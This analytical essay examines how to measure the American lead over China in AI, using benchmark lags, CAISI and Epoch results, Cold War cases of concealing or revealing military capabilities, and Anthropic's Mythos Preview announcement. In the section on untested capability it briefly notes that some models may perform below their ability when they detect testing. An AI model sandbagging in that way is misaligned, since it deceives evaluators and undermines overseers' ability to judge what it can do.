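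A country with more chips can run more copies of a model and more experiments to develop the next one, so its stock of chips is better evidence of how long a lead will last than its models' current scores. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 counts 50 models from the United States and 30 from China, and puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, while China led in publications and robots. These counts are evidence of effort, which the two countries distribute differently.

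### Turning a gap into months

Nobody observes "months behind" directly. The simplest way to compute it is to divide the gap in scores by the rate of progress:

months behind = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, a 7-point gap amounts to a six-month lead. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, which would make the same gap a fourteen-month lead. So when progress speeds up, a lead measured in months can shrink even if the gap in ability stays the same.

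A measured lead of six months means that the leader took six months to get from the rival's current level to its own. The rival may need more time to cover the same distance because it has fewer chips, or less because it can copy the leader.

Time horizons need a slightly different calculation because they grow by doubling. The gap between the two models is the number of doublings between them multiplied by the time one doubling takes. Going from 60 minutes to 320 takes about 2.4 doublings. METR estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which gives a gap of seven months. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, put the doubling time at roughly four months, which gives a gap of nearly ten months. Anthropic released the two models nine months apart.

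Epoch AI compares countries without using the rate. For each day since 2023, it takes the score of the best Chinese model and counts back to the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model caught up with GPT-4, which had been released fourteen months earlier. The seven-month figure is an average over nearly three years, and the newest models in the data date from December 2025. It therefore does not measure the gap in spring 2026, though people quote it that way.

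Measuring a lead by dates tends to give a shorter gap than dividing the difference in scores by the rate of progress. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is close to a comparison of China and the United States. But at a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to close.

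The main reason is that progress comes in jumps. A record stands until somebody beats it, so the last day on which the American leader was "no better" can fall months after the leader first reached that level. The one-point tolerance shortens the measured lag by almost another month. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that any match between single models has this problem. Dating the lag from the nearest American model above the Chinese one makes it too short, and dating it from the nearest one below makes it too long. The blogger prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' records and compare those.

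DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, shows how much the choice matters. Its score on Epoch's index was 149.2 as of 1 September 2026. The lags in this table are calculated from the index values of that date.

| Way of counting the lag | American reference point | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From the last American record below V4's score | o3-pro, June 2025 | 10.4 |
| From the date when the trend line of records reaches V4's score | Mid-July 2025 | 9.2 |
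| From the first American record above V4's score | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 |
| By Epoch's rule for comparing countries | The day GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5, October 2025 | 6.5 |
| Gap to the best American model, divided by 14 points a year | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 10.7 |

Every row uses the same index and the same Chinese model. Two of the results are also very sensitive to small changes. GPT-5.5 Pro came out the day before V4, and if DeepSeek had released V4 two days earlier, the result in the last row would have been eight months. Under Epoch's rule, GPT-5 Pro counts as better than V4 because it scored 1.05 points more, just over the one-point tolerance. A gap a tenth of a point smaller would have shortened the lag to about five months, even though V4's score is uncertain by about two points in either direction.

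### American and Chinese models in spring 2026

CAISI tested V4 in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, because it performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own technical report gave a more flattering picture. By its figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. The difference between eight months and two comes mostly from the tests each side used. These are some of CAISI's results:

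| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics competition) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

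V4 is seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 34 points behind on PortBench, another test of software engineering. The SWE-bench tasks are public, so a developer can train on them, on purpose or by accident, while CAISI built PortBench itself and has kept the tasks private. Such contamination may explain part of the difference between the two results, but it can't explain all of it. The gap is just as wide on the hacking puzzles, which CAISI took from a university's training platform rather than writing itself. V4 also does best on questions with short answers and worst on jobs that take many steps, which would produce much the same pattern without any contamination.

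CAISI took some care to be fair. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, on a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it was running the model correctly. But it is not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the agency describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI also has to keep PortBench's tasks secret to stop developers from training on them. A Chinese official who suspects exaggeration therefore can't settle the matter by examining the tasks, and a test that could convince a rival would need a different design.

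Epoch's index gives CAISI some independent support, since it also puts V4 within a point of GPT-5. It ranks two other Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, both released earlier that April, slightly above V4, but by less than the error in the scores. If Kimi K2.6 represents China on the day of V4's release, Epoch's rule gives a lag of about five months, and dividing the gap by the rate gives about nine.

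Stanford's AI Index is the exception. According to Caixin Global, it put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% and described them as close to parity. This percentage is hard to interpret. If it compares two Elo ratings of around 1,500, the gap is some 40 points, and the American model would win about 56% of comparisons. The percentage would then mean nothing, because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often either model wins. If the percentage compares scores on a benchmark that both models have nearly mastered, it could hide a gap as wide as the one CAISI found on PortBench.

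For spring 2026, a lag of five to ten months is well supported, but a lag of two months is not. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, against 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, the American leader at the time. By both ways of counting, K3 was about four and a half months behind. Depending on the method, that one release shortened the lag by as little as a few weeks or as much as half.

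Peak scores also leave out price. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price that it could find, and V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. A country some months behind that can run its models cheaply may be able to use them more widely than the leader uses its best models.

### Saturated tests and changing set-ups

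A test can't separate two models that both pass nearly all of it. GPT-5.5 and V4 each solved 96% of the PUMaC problems, but that doesn't show that China had caught up, because the test had too few hard questions to tell the models apart. METR has the same trouble with time horizons. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A lead at the very front is therefore the hardest kind to measure, because existing tests are usually too easy for the best model.

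OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. So a difference of a few points between two top models may reflect the benchmark's faults more than a difference in ability.

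Results also depend on the test set-up. A model needs software around it, often called a harness, which feeds it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than those of other testers, probably because of differences in instructions, harness and the amount of text it lets a model process. The largest recent example is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that people can solve completely. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

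The two scores are useful for different purposes. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other developers' models, since they all ran with the same harness. But a government asking what Astra can do for its owner should look at 99.9%, because the owner would use the better harness. A common set-up allows a fair ranking but probably understates what every model can do. If each developer uses its own set-up, the scores are closer to what the models can do, but they also depend on how hard each developer tried.

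In June 2026, METR gave three different values for the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cautioned that the figures were not robust. Epoch's index has a single score for Sol, 161.1, but its 90% interval is nearly six points wide, or about five months of progress. A rival relying on either organisation's results could not say with confidence whether Sol was ahead of OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.5 Pro.

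### What nobody has tested

Beyond its measured performance, a model may have latent capability, meaning things it could do with the right prompting, tools or further training but that no test has yet shown. Testers call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and it can add the equivalent of months of apparent progress.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day. The Pro version uses more computing power on each question and scores three points higher on Epoch's index, a gap equal to two and a half months of progress at the current rate. DeepSeek provides a larger example. In August it released a new version of V4 Pro, which scored 155.2 against the original's 149.2. If, as the name suggests, the company improved the same underlying model with more training, then more training could already have raised V4's score by about six points when CAISI tested it in April.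 An American official who read CAISI's report would have known what V4 could do that month, but could easily have underestimated how much DeepSeek could improve it.

The limits that make tests comparable also lower the models' scores. CAISI gave each model at most a million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes, weighted in CAISI's count) for each PortBench task or hacking puzzle. But a state determined to break into a particular network would use many more tokens, try many times, and give the model whatever specialised tools its hackers already had.

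The measurements also miss models that have not been released. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Epoch counts from release, so its measurements miss nearly four months, although the version OpenAI released may have been better than the one it announced. Four months is more than half of Epoch's average gap between the two countries. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't tell which country's unreleased models are further ahead of its public ones.

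Each government sees its own country's unreleased models more easily than the other's. If each compares its own country's unreleased models with the other's published ones, Washington will overestimate the American lead and Beijing will underestimate it. Their estimates could differ by several months even if both assess their evidence honestly and carefully. Some models may also perform below their ability because they detect that they are being tested, and an outside tester has no sure way to rule this out.

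### Chinese military writing on AI and nuclear weapons

A general could not predict who would win a war even from perfect benchmark scores. The closest thing to a military benchmark is the hacking puzzle, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI's set has 285 of them, and GPT-5.5 solves more than twice as many as V4. Puzzles don't have defenders who notice an intruder and respond, though the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview used more realistic simulated networks. Nobody outside government has published even this much for most other military uses. Strong test results also don't guarantee success in the physical world. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report, AI systems now match or beat human baselines in science and coding, but robots succeed at only about 12% of real-world tasks.

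Chinese military researchers have formed a view of the American lead anyway. In November 2026 Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of the *New York Times*, published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Web, summarises his review. China's nuclear deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving an American first strike to hit back, and many of the studies warn that AI could help American forces find, track and destroy those missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

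Experts Buckley consulted thought the worry was sincere. Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, told him that Beijing thinks AI makes its missiles much less likely to survive. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote that the risks are a serious concern there. Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry. Chinese interest in military AI extends beyond nuclear planning. Yuan (2026), who surveys Chinese thinking on the subject, cites a 2024 article on how AI changes the balance between attack and defence, and a 2026 article on how generative AI could strengthen armies in future wars.

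The studies do not show that the United States can find China's missiles, and the benchmarks in this section do not measure that ability. To track a mobile launcher, an army needs satellites, radar, aircraft, fast communications and a weapon that can arrive before the launcher moves. AI could speed up the analysis, but the rest depends on equipment unrelated to a model's score. The 90-second figure describes how quickly American leaders might decide, not how well their forces could detect launchers.

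There are also reasons to read the studies with caution. Military researchers in any country get money when their superiors take a foreign threat seriously, and Chinese researchers publish some of their work knowing that Americans will read it. Both facts would make the published fears larger than the private ones. A review by a foreign newspaper also covers only open publications, while the estimates that Chinese commanders use are secret, and the fears in them could be larger or smaller.

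China's actions fit the worry, but they don't prove that AI caused them. China has about 620 warheads, according to a Federation of American Scientists figure that Buckley cites, and forecasters widely expect it to have about 1,000 by 2030. It has spread its forces out, built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. Its military is also experimenting with AI that would help its missiles evade defences. Work on the silos began before today's AI models existed, so fear of those models can't have been the original reason for the silos.

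Estimates of China's warhead stockpile agree more closely than estimates of the AI lag. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimated the stockpile at about 600 warheads in July, about 3% from the number in the *Times*. China doesn't publish the total, but outsiders agree closely on it because silos, submarines and missile bases are large enough for satellites to photograph. Estimates of the lag for V4 differed by a factor of five, even though anyone could download its weights.

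Whether a rival will overrate or underrate an American lead probably depends on the kind of lead. It is more likely to underrate a lead in general ability, because its own companies publish the tests they do well on, saturated benchmarks and users' votes make the gap look small, and comparisons leave out the leader's unreleased models. In April 2026, a minister in Beijing who read only DeepSeek's report and the news coverage of Stanford's would have concluded that the race was nearly level.

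On military effects, and especially on nuclear forces, the rival is more likely to overrate the lead, or at least to plan as if it were large, because underrating it is much more dangerous. If Chinese planners wrongly assume that American AI can find their missiles, they will spend money on silos and submarines they don't need, but if they wrongly assume that it can't, they may lose the ability to retaliate. Public test results would not reassure them, because no public test measures this capability. The leading country's announcements would not reassure them either, since it would have strong reasons to deny the capability if it had it.

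The argument is weaker because governments do not always plan for the worst. Beria underrated the bomb in 1941 even though, as with AI, underrating it was a worse mistake than overrating it. But Soviet leaders then had no nuclear force to lose, and no state had yet shown that an atomic bomb was possible. China has a nuclear arsenal, and its planners have spent decades thinking about how an American strike might destroy it. They can worry that AI might make such a strike more effective without believing that the American lead in AI is large.

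## Why showing a capability can give it away

Suppose American forces could use AI to find China's mobile missile launchers. They could prove it by handing Beijing a map of where the launchers had been the week before. Chinese officers would compare the map with their own records, see which launchers the Americans had missed, and change whatever had given the others away. The United States might then lose the ability within months.

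The American political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long analyse this problem in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). They use the term "clandestine capability" for an ability that loses much of its value once the opponent knows how it works, usually because it depends on a weakness the opponent can repair. A tank with a better gun still works after the opponent has read about it, but a route into the opponent's computers stops working when the opponent fixes the flaw it relies on.

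A state that hides such a capability may win a war with it, but until then its rivals remain, in the words of *Conceal or Reveal?*, "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". An earlier article, Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), uses the example of *Dr. Strangelove*, a film in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but has not yet told the world. An American general who hears about it too late calls it a trick. Green and Long expect real governments to be just as sceptical of a rival that claims, without proof, that it can find their submarines or disable their missiles.

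### When a state can afford to reveal

Scholars had mostly assumed that states keep clandestine capabilities secret. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, for example, saw little use in revealing a new weapon in peacetime, since its main value lay in its effect in war. Green and Long think the choice depends on the capability's uniqueness, meaning whether the state has other ways to do the same job, and on how easily the adversary can respond. A state should be most willing to reveal a capability when it has substitutes for it and the adversary would be slow to find a countermeasure. In the summary of their article, a capability that "can potentially be duplicated" is one that the state can duplicate within its own arsenal, not one that a rival could copy.

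Green and Long's examples come from the 1980s. According to East German intelligence, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING, which could disrupt Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The programme was valuable and the Soviet Union could have countered it fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret. But in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. This disclosure was less risky because the Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence service was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its communications.

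The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. In an interview for the journal *International Security* (2021), Long says that a state fighting for survival will use whatever it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make an opponent back down, but the opponent can repair its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. He thinks disclosure is most useful in long peacetime competition, when a state can lock in what it gains. A country that used an AI lead to obtain an agreement would therefore need it working before its rival caught up.

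### American submarines and Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was very good at this, and it valued the tracking partly as a warning that the Soviet Union was preparing for a major war, which few other sources could give. American officials also thought the Soviet navy could counter the tracking fairly easily, for example by making its submarines quieter. Both conditions favoured secrecy, and the United States kept the capability secret.

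A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, then gave the secret to Moscow. The Soviet Union built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay near home, where other Soviet forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track them. This is good evidence that officials had been right to fear countermeasures, though the leak may not explain the whole change. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) notes that the Soviet navy had long preferred to fight defensively and that longer-range missiles made this possible.

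By the 1980s the United States could find Soviet submarines again, and its admirals talked about this much more openly, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that Soviet shipyards would have great trouble building truly quiet submarines even if the Soviets knew how the Americans were finding them. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial strength too high to climb. Officials could also discuss the threat to Soviet submarines without describing their methods. Perse (1986) found in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security 1970 to 1985* that they often said the Soviet Union itself expected Western forces to attack its missile submarines.

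Long judges the disclosures of the 1980s "fairly effective". This is harder to check than the account of the leak, because it depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without the disclosures, and the evidence he cites in the interview comes from the American side.

### Stealth aircraft and a rigged missile test

Mahnken (2020) goes further than Green and Long, arguing in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal a capability in order to provoke a response, especially an expensive one. His main cases are American stealth aircraft.

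The first stealth test aircraft flew in 1977, and Soviet radars could barely detect it. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States was developing stealth technology. The F-117, a small attack aircraft, entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not show it to the public until November 1988. The Pentagon unveiled a larger stealth aircraft, the B-2 bomber, twelve days later. The Air Force had ranked security above performance, schedule and cost in the B-2 programme, and secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the price.

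Secrecy protected the design better than it protected the idea. The American magazine *Aviation Week* reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying for work on a stealth aircraft, less than a year after the first studies. The Pentagon could tolerate this because it had good evidence that Soviet engineers were far behind, some of it probably from Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar designer who spied for the United States. A 1985 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet Union increased its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year.

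Mahnken presents this as a model of concealing and then revealing a capability for strategic advantage, but party politics set much of the timetable. Brown's announcement shocked the people running the programme, and he made it partly to deflect criticism of President Carter for cancelling another bomber. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. The Soviet spending is also uncertain evidence, because Soviet air defences had to stop the other bombers and cruise missiles the United States was building.

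Stealth shows how a state can reveal what a weapon achieves without revealing how it does so. According to Green and Long, American intelligence apparently learned what Soviet spies wanted to know about Western technology and fed them misleading details. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth, even though Moscow knew the technology was real. Holmes recommends the same approach in general terms. A navy could convince others that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical data secret.

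But a state that hides how a capability works can also fake the capability. The Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984 tested whether an American interceptor could hit an incoming nuclear warhead. By Mahnken's account, it was also part of an effort to deceive the Soviet Union about American missile defence. Its directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. On the fourth attempt, they removed the explosives but illuminated the target, which made it easier for the interceptor's heat sensors to find, and officials announced a success.

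Mahnken reports that American technology made a strong impression in Moscow. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Soviet leaders took President Reagan's missile defence plans as a real threat. He was describing the plans as a whole, so his account does not show that the rigged test persuaded anyone. The Pentagon ended the deception partly because Moscow, if it found out, would start to doubt real American technology. The Soviet Union had tried a similar deception in 1955, staging a flypast that made its few M-4 bombers look like many. A government that remembers such cases has good reason to distrust an AI demonstration if the side in the lead chose the task, ran the test and kept the method secret.

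### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, are more optimistic than Long about disclosure in a crisis. They used a formal model, a mathematical description of two states bargaining, which they built at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. It gives three situations in which a state should reveal a secret capability:

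- A much stronger state faces a rival that underestimates it. Revealing the capability can replace a show of force, provided that the rival notices and revises its estimate.
- Two states are about equally strong, but one of them is gambling because it thinks it is losing. The other can reveal a capability to make the gamble look worse and buy time for talks.
- A state's forces have done badly in another war, and rivals have started to think less of them. The state can show off new technology to compensate. On this reasoning, the authors expect Russia to display more new weapons than the United States in the coming years, because of its losses in Ukraine.

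The case of equal powers is the most doubtful. If two states are closely matched, a secret capability may be what keeps them equal, so losing it would do serious harm. The stronger state in the first situation would suffer less from the loss because it probably has other ways to win, as Green and Long's uniqueness condition also implies. Mahnken adds that unveiling a weapon in a crisis is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for the conflict. It can also be hard to tell whether a demonstration has worked. Stalin refused to look frightened in 1945, and an American observer could easily have taken this as a sign that the demonstration had failed.

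### Countering and copying

Green and Long's two conditions mainly concern a rival that learns how a capability works and blocks it, but a rival might also copy it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2020) raised this risk of spreading technology in *Correspondence*, a reply to Green and Long in the same journal. Copying ends the lead but, unlike blocking, leaves the capability intact. American atomic bombs were just as destructive after the Soviet test of 1949, but the United States no longer had a monopoly.

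The atomic bomb lost little military value by being seen because nobody had a ready defence against it. The Soviet Union could only try to shoot down the aircraft that carried it, and by Mahnken's figures spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons from 1945 to the early 1960s. The bomb's uniqueness was a reason for secrecy, but this hardly mattered because the bomb was so hard to counter. Demonstrating it harmed the United States through copying instead. The Smyth Report made copying a little easier, but it still took the Soviet Union four years.

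AI models are more like the bomb than like a secret way to track submarines, because a rival can't make another country's model worse at mathematics by fixing a weakness of its own. But they are much easier to copy than the bomb was. Chinese models were only months behind American ones in the spring of 2026, so a leader that showed its rival what to imitate could lose much of its advantage in less than a year.

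### What an AI leader can afford to show

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an intruder into a computer system, and it fits Green and Long's definition exactly. The owner of the system can often fix it by changing a few lines of code and distributing the update, after which the secret is useless. The uniqueness condition matters here because an AI model that is good at hacking may find many vulnerabilities. The model's owner could tell a rival about one flaw in the rival's own software and keep the rest secret. The rival could check the claim without trusting anyone. It still couldn't be sure that a model had found the flaw, since human hackers also find flaws. The warning might also prompt the rival to search all its systems with its own models. The leader therefore gives up little by revealing one flaw, but only while it can keep finding others.

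Research methods are harder to show safely. A new training technique may be the leader's only real advantage over a rival with similar chips, and the rival could start using it as soon as somebody described it. Both of Green and Long's conditions favor secrecy here. The leader can publish the results and keep the method to itself, as the Pentagon did with stealth. But rivals can still learn from the results that a line of research is worth paying for, as they did from Hiroshima. And without the method, a rival has to take the developer's word for how the model produced the results.

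Letting a rival use the model would be more convincing, but it allows distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rival asks the stronger model many difficult questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It then gives its model problems with answers that a computer can check and rewards it for solving them. A model learns little at this stage from problems it never solves. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) explains that a model already trained on good examples can solve more of the problems, so it learns from harder ones and develops better strategies. Those gains can then improve the training of the next model. The copied answers therefore give the rival a growing advantage, and it avoids much of the work that the leader had to do.

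Distillation does not make the leader's model worse, so Green and Long's question about countermeasures does not cover the main harm. Their uniqueness condition is still useful. If a developer already sells a model to the public, letting a foreign government test it gives away almost nothing more. Testing gives away much more when the developer has held the model back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The amount given away also depends on how many answers the rival can collect. An inspector who sees a hundred answers in a supervised room takes home far less training material than a customer who collects millions, but the inspector also learns less about what the model can do. Cryptographic methods might eventually let a developer prove a test result while revealing even less.

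Of the leader's advantages, computing power loses the least from disclosure. Chips work just as well after a rival learns how many there are, and a rival that wants as many needs time to buy or make them, house them and find the electricity. Computing power is probably also the leader's least replaceable advantage, so the uniqueness condition favours secrecy, but the rival's slow response matters more. American admirals made the same judgement about Soviet shipyards in the 1980s. Disclosure could still give an enemy a list of targets or persuade a rival to build faster, much as the bombing of Hiroshima did.

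| What the leader shows | Does it have substitutes? | What the rival can do | Cost of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One software vulnerability | Yes, if its models keep finding more | Fix the flaw, often quickly | Low for one, high for the whole stock |
| A research method | Often not | Copy it, if it has enough chips | High |
| Free use of an unreleased model | Few | Train its own model on the outputs | High |
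| Free use of a model already on sale | Yes | Little that it can't do already | Very low |
| The scale of its computing power | No | Build more, over years | Low |
| A way to find missiles or submarines | Few | Hide them better | Very high |

The last row matters most to Chinese planners, and Green and Long's argument applies most directly to it. Experts disagree about how much there is to reveal. In a separate study of American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles, Long and Green conclude that nuclear forces are far more vulnerable than most analysts think. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, finds that AI can modestly improve submarine detection by helping analyze underwater sound, but that a serious threat to missile submarines is very unlikely in the coming decades. If Sanchez is right, the United States might want to reassure Beijing by showing how little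 it can detect. To do that convincingly, it would have to reveal how its sensors perform, and Chinese submarine crews could use that information to avoid them.

Of the large parts of an AI lead, computing power gives away the least when shown, but it is a poor guide to what the models can do, as the comparison of Kimi K2 Thinking with Grok 4 suggests. To demonstrate ability, a leader could use what Mahnken calls a divestiture, showing a capability that is about to lose its value anyway. He also argues that a state can reveal more when its next advance is nearly ready. An AI developer with a better model in training could let a rival's experts examine the old one closely, and perhaps explain some of its methods. The experts would get reliable evidence of how good the leader's models had been several months earlier, but would still have to guess how good the new one was.

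## A test case: the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed a head start. The announcement is the nearest thing so far to a public demonstration of an AI lead. Anthropic described a new ability, gave some evidence that outsiders could check, and let only a chosen group use the model. Because a private company made the demonstration, the audience included officials in Washington as well as Beijing.

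### What Anthropic revealed and withheld

In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It said that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), Mythos Preview found nearly 300 flaws in Firefox, where an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20.

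The company described three discoveries in more detail. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a set of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. The model had combined these flaws to take full control of a machine.

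The developers had repaired all of these before Anthropic described them, so Anthropic lost little by showing them. They are a small example of Mahnken's divestiture. They were also good evidence, because any competent programmer can look at the old code and see the mistake. But programmers can't tell from the code how much help the model had from Anthropic's engineers.

Most of the flaws had not yet been fixed, and for many of these Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work back from the string to the document, and changing one letter of the document produces a different string. When Anthropic releases the details of a flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written exactly that text in April. Until then a sceptic can learn almost nothing from the hash, because the hash of a trivial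 bug's description would look much the same.

Anthropic shared the model itself through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

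Everyone else got documents about the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, and had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic also wrote that the new hacking abilities were another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese official could therefore read the same announcement as both a plan to defend the world's software and a declaration of rivalry with China.

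### The British test

The best outside check came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and covered only part of what Anthropic had claimed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, which used hacking puzzles like those in CAISI's set, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

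The second test was closer to a real attack. The institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take people about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens for each attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The institute thought that a larger budget would have improved the results.

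A success rate based on ten attempts is very uncertain. If the model finished 3 of 10, its true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps gives a more stable comparison with Opus 4.6, and the difference is smaller than in the headline.

The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected companies on its own once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which included industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the section with office computers, so the failure doesn't show whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

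A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on the first simulation is weak evidence of improvement, since a gap that large would occur nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally good. The second simulation is better evidence, because no model had completed it before.

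For a rival government, these results were stronger evidence than Anthropic's own figures. The institute designed the tests, had run them on earlier models from several companies, and published the tests' limits along with the scores. But Britain is an American ally, and the tests did not address Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws. Readers had to judge that claim from the examples that had been repaired, the hashes, and whatever the partners chose to report.

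### Chinese technology media and industry analysts

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic anyway. *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions published by ChinaTalk, an American newsletter about Chinese technology, describes the mood as slightly grudging respect, with few people loudly doubting the company. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, where some people call Claude the "anti-China AI", but many Chinese programmers still use them. They had probably judged Anthropic's earlier models for themselves, which would make the new claims easier to believe.

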